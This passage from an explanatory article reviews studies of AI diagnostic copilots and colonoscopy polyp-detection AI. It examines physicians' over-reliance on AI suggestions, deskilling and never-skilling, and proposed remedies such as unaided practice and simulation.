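Some co-pilots listen to the consultation and update their advice throughout, so neither the physician nor the AI gives a first opinion in the usual sense. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested one with 13 family physicians in Madrid, who each held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by GPT-4o. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, the physician's screen showed a changing list of possible diagnoses and suggested questions and examinations. The physicians had no AI advice in the other 120, and they could not use outside references in any of the consultations.

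At the end, the physician submitted up to three diagnoses. After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, the correct diagnosis was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The physician's first choice was correct in 57.0% with the AI and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI may therefore have been more useful for adding diagnoses to the list than for choosing among them. The ban on references probably made the benefit look larger than it would be in a clinic, where physicians without AI can look things up.

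The researchers also found that when the AI's main suggestion was wrong and physicians could see it, their first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time. These matches can't all be attributed to over-reliance, because physicians and AI systems often make the same mistakes. If a patient with a clot in the lung describes what sounds like a chest infection, both may independently diagnose an infection.

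To estimate how often physicians would make the same mistakes as the AI without its influence, the researchers ran it silently in the consultations without visible advice. Physicians matched its hidden wrong suggestions 38.8% of the time. At this baseline rate, about 20 of the roughly 28 matches in the 51 consultations with a visible wrong suggestion would be expected anyway, so the AI may have caused the other eight or nine. The difference of 17 percentage points in match rates is inconclusive, because its confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 36.8.

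Visible suggestions seem to have influenced physicians about as much when they were right as when they were wrong. If the AI's main suggestion was correct in all the remaining consultations, physicians' first diagnoses matched it in 73 of 89 consultations when it was visible and 47 of 73 when it was hidden. That is a rise of about 18 percentage points, compared with 16 in the raw figures for wrong suggestions. This would mean that *c* and *w* increased together, and that the physicians gained mainly because the AI was right more often than it was wrong.

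The hidden baseline isn't perfect, because visible advice can change the conversation. A physician who follows the AI's prompts asks different questions, and the AI then bases its next suggestions on the answers. The physician's suspicions can also influence the AI. A doctor who suspects acid reflux may ask about meals but not the patient's legs, leaving the AI with no information about a swollen calf. Software can withhold her written diagnosis from the AI, but it can't easily hide the suspicions that her questions reveal.

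At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant and supplied the licence. Three independent physicians judged the diagnoses without knowing whether the AI had been visible, and the researchers published their data and code. These safeguards limit how much the company could have influenced the main result.

The benefit appeared to be concentrated in the harder half of the cases. With the AI, accuracy was 44 points higher in the hardest quarter, 31 points higher in the next hardest, not clearly different in the third, and eight points lower in the easiest. This pattern may not mean that the AI helps more with unusual patients, because the researchers defined difficulty by how often physicians without AI got each case wrong. With only about three such attempts per case, some cases would count as hard through bad luck and then look easier in the AI group even if the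 AI had no effect. Others would count as easy through good luck, producing an apparent decline. A fairer test would have other physicians rate the difficulty of each case before the study began.

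## Colonoscopists' skill after working with AI

Asking physicians to assess a case before they see the AI's answer helps only if they can judge the case without it. If they can't, they can reject wrong advice only by luck. In the formula for team accuracy, lost skill lowers *r* (a clinician's accuracy after rejecting wrong advice) and probably raises *w* (the share of wrong advice she follows).

If, after some years with the co-pilot, the trusting clinician from the invented example saw her *r* fall from 0.70 to 0.55 and her *w* rise from 0.60 to 0.70, the team's accuracy on ordinary patients would fall by about one percentage point, from 0.883 to 0.872. On unusual patients, for whom the AI is wrong half the time, it would fall by almost six percentage points, from 0.615 to 0.558.

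Colonoscopy is a good place to look for a loss of skill, because doctors do the examination many times and a standard score measures how well they do it. The doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer. Her adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The AI marks anything on the live video that looks like a growth.

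### Four clinics in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. The clinics were taking part in a trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared AI-free colonoscopies from about three months before AI was introduced with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors who performed them had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

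The doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference. The Hospitalist quotes the researchers as saying that they had expected a small effect at most, and that a fall of this size "points to a genuine change in behavior".

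### What else changed that winter

On 1 January 2022, partway through the second period, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The clinics filled the free slots with diagnostic patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggests that this extra work, rather than the AI, may have tired or hurried the doctors. The increase in their total work was smaller than these figures imply, because the figures leave out the screening examinations that had stopped. The study has no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have been the most direct check on whether they were hurrying.

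The waiting lists are a bigger problem, because they may have brought in patients who were less likely to have adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues answer that the mix of patients should have raised detection, since more of the later patients were men (45% against 38%) and more had sedation. The point about men is fair, but sedation made no clear difference to detection in the study's data. The later patients were also slightly younger. Statistical adjustment can't settle whether the change in patients lowered detection, because the reason for the examination was missing in more than a third of cases.

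The fall was also very uneven, as these rates calculated from the published counts show.

| | Before AI | After AI, on AI-free days |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) |
| Clinic 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) |
| Clinic 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) |
| Clinic 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) |

Clinics 1 and 3 started with the highest rates and fell most. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean as a possible reason, since a clinic that has had an unusually good autumn will tend to look worse by spring, with or without AI. This is a weaker explanation for the overall fall, because the researchers didn't choose the four clinics for their good autumn. The rate for the five women, who account for about two-thirds of the overall fall, went from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could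 be chance.

The detection rate in colonoscopies with AI is the hardest result to explain by lost skill. In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these colonoscopies, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before AI was introduced. An earlier trial of the same device had reported a relative gain in detection of about 20%. If the patients were comparable and the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, the rate with AI should have been about 34%. One possible explanation is that a factor such as healthier patients lowered detection in every examination that winter.

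Budzyń and colleagues prefer another explanation, that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had already become worse without it. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), which gives some support to a real decline in performance, because healthier patients should have had fewer of them. But that comparison is based on only about 49 advanced adenomas before and 41 after.

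### Lost skill or lost attention

Three months is a short time to forget a skill practised for 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without the AI, and they cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI. A doctor used to waiting for the AI to draw a box may search less actively without it. That would be a habit, and she might be able to drop it quickly.

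Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, call the change "skill reallocation". They argue that doctors leave the frame-by-frame watching to the AI and focus on other things, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. In their view, this is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. The explanation is plausible, but they go too far in saying that the Polish study shows this. The Polish researchers didn't measure where the doctors' attention went, and the unchanged rate of advanced adenomas gives no sign of a compensating gain.

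In its reply to three letters, including one from van de Sande and colleagues, the Polish team called its study hypothesis-generating and asked for trials with proper control groups. Sánchez also treats evidence from before-and-after studies like this one as a signal to investigate rather than a demonstrated effect.

### Results from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a prospective trial at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 mm across.

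| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The interval corresponds to a range from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so the trial is evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish one, but not against a somewhat smaller loss.

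Both results could be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI entirely by the last phase, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using the AI. The Norwegian measure also excludes growths under 5 mm, which are easy to miss and may be the ones the Polish doctors became worse at finding. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

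*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. In 4,712 matched colonoscopies, adenoma detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who started with detection rates of at least 25% kept improving. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, treats this as robust evidence against deskilling, though it notes that the team included developers of the AI. The editorial wrongly places the Polish decline mainly among less experienced doctors, since all 19 doctors in the Polish study were veterans.

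A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that in the Japanese data, doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers more often in the rooms without AI, where the rate of invasive cancer was more than double. The letter attributes this to the AI distracting doctors with trivial growths. But invasive cancers are usually hard to overlook, so a difference this large more probably means that the patients in the two sets of rooms differed. If sicker patients increasingly went to the AI-free rooms over the three years, this could have masked a decline in doctors' skill.

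### Doctors who never learn the skill

HIFA's *The Lancet* (2025), an extract from an article by Tyler Berzin, distinguishes deskilling, or losing a skill, from "never-skilling", or failing to acquire it. A third term, "mis-skilling", means picking up the AI's errors. Never-skilling is harder to detect than deskilling because trainees have no earlier performance to compare with, so researchers have to compare trainees who learned with AI to trainees who learned without it.

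*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors in Krakow, three who trained with AI and three who trained without it. Each did at least 500 supervised colonoscopies during training. The researchers then looked at each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies after training, all done without AI. The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others, which is the opposite of what never-skilling would produce. The AI-trained doctors also spent nearly a minute longer inspecting the bowel. Orzeszko and colleagues think the alerts, including the false ones, taught them to look carefully.

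The published confidence interval (2.9 to 7.6 points) overstates how certain this result is. It treats the 6,000 colonoscopies as independent, but the comparison is between only six doctors, three of them trained with AI, who also had different mentors. Trainees' detection rates vary widely anyway, from 14% to 36% in one study that Orzeszko and colleagues cite. Even if all three AI-trained doctors had outscored the other three, that would happen by chance one time in 20.

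The less experienced doctors in Norway, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, found more polyps while they had the AI but didn't keep the improvement. Their unadjusted detection rate was higher in the last phase than in the first, mainly because the doctors with the highest rates did a larger share of the examinations. After adjustment for differences between the doctors, but not between their patients, the group's rate was about the same in both phases (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). Doctors early in their careers would normally improve over the roughly 17 months between those phases, so the lack of change could mean that they learned less than they otherwise would have. The estimate is also imprecise, because three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

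Clearer evidence of never-skilling comes from outside medicine. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a randomized trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the AI group did especially badly at finding errors in code. This result may apply more to LLM advisers than to colonoscopy. When a box on a video shows a trainee where to look, she still has to examine the growth and decide what it is, but she has much less to work out when an LLM supplies a finished diagnosis.

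Some lost skills stop mattering. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they no longer need to, because the newer methods can deal with many of the complications. Spotting ordinary adenomas unaided could also become unnecessary. This is less likely for patients unfamiliar to the AI, because the AI itself may fail on them.

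### Practice without the AI

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". The most common proposal is regular work with the AI switched off. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend it for practising doctors, and Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov recommend it for trainees in a letter published beside theirs, but neither letter includes data.

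The colonoscopy studies provide indirect and conflicting evidence on whether regular practice without AI preserves skill. The Polish doctors did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period, far more than any hospital is likely to schedule, and their unaided detection still fell. Either the fall had little to do with skill, or practice alone doesn't prevent it. In the Japanese study, where half of the rooms had no AI, detection did not fall. Neither study included doctors who used AI all the time, so neither can show whether unaided work preserved anyone's skill. A trial could assign some doctors to constant AI and others to AI with regular breaks, then test both groups without it.

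Doctors would also miss more adenomas during unaided practice. Suppose a doctor does 1,000 colonoscopies a year and switches the AI off for 100 of them. The AI raised detection by about three percentage points in the Polish clinics and eight in a pooled analysis of 20 randomized trials, so between three and eight more patients a year would go home with an undetected adenoma. Most of these adenomas would be tiny, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, notes that no randomized trial has yet shown that AI in colonoscopy reduces cancers or deaths. Missing them may be acceptable, but hospitals should know that the benefit of unaided practice is equally unproven.

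Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. This is sensible for a department, but individual doctors do too few colonoscopies for it to work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies by the same doctor before the change and another 820 after it. At 100 a year, that would take about 16 years.

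If doctors committed to a judgement before seeing the AI's, they would practise unaided on every case, and every patient would still benefit from the AI. However, the experiments on the order of assessment measured only the answers doctors gave at the time, not whether the method helped them keep their ability to work alone. The method suits a mammogram, which stays on the screen, better than a live video. A colonoscopist would have to inspect each stretch of bowel alone and then again with the AI, which would lengthen the examination.

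Simulation puts no patient at risk. Orzeszko and colleagues cite studies in which intensive simulator training early on improved trainees' later colonoscopies on patients, and in which the skills lasted for several months. They regard it as a supplement to conventional training. These studies involved beginners, so they don't show that simulation maintains an experienced doctor's ability to spot growths. But a simulator could show her cases she seldom sees in an ordinary week and give her the right answer at the end. Pedersen and colleagues warn that precancerous changes in patients with inflammatory bowel disease can look different and that the AI's training data may not have covered them. A session could include recordings of such patients in which the AI marked nothing, and measure how many of the growths she found.
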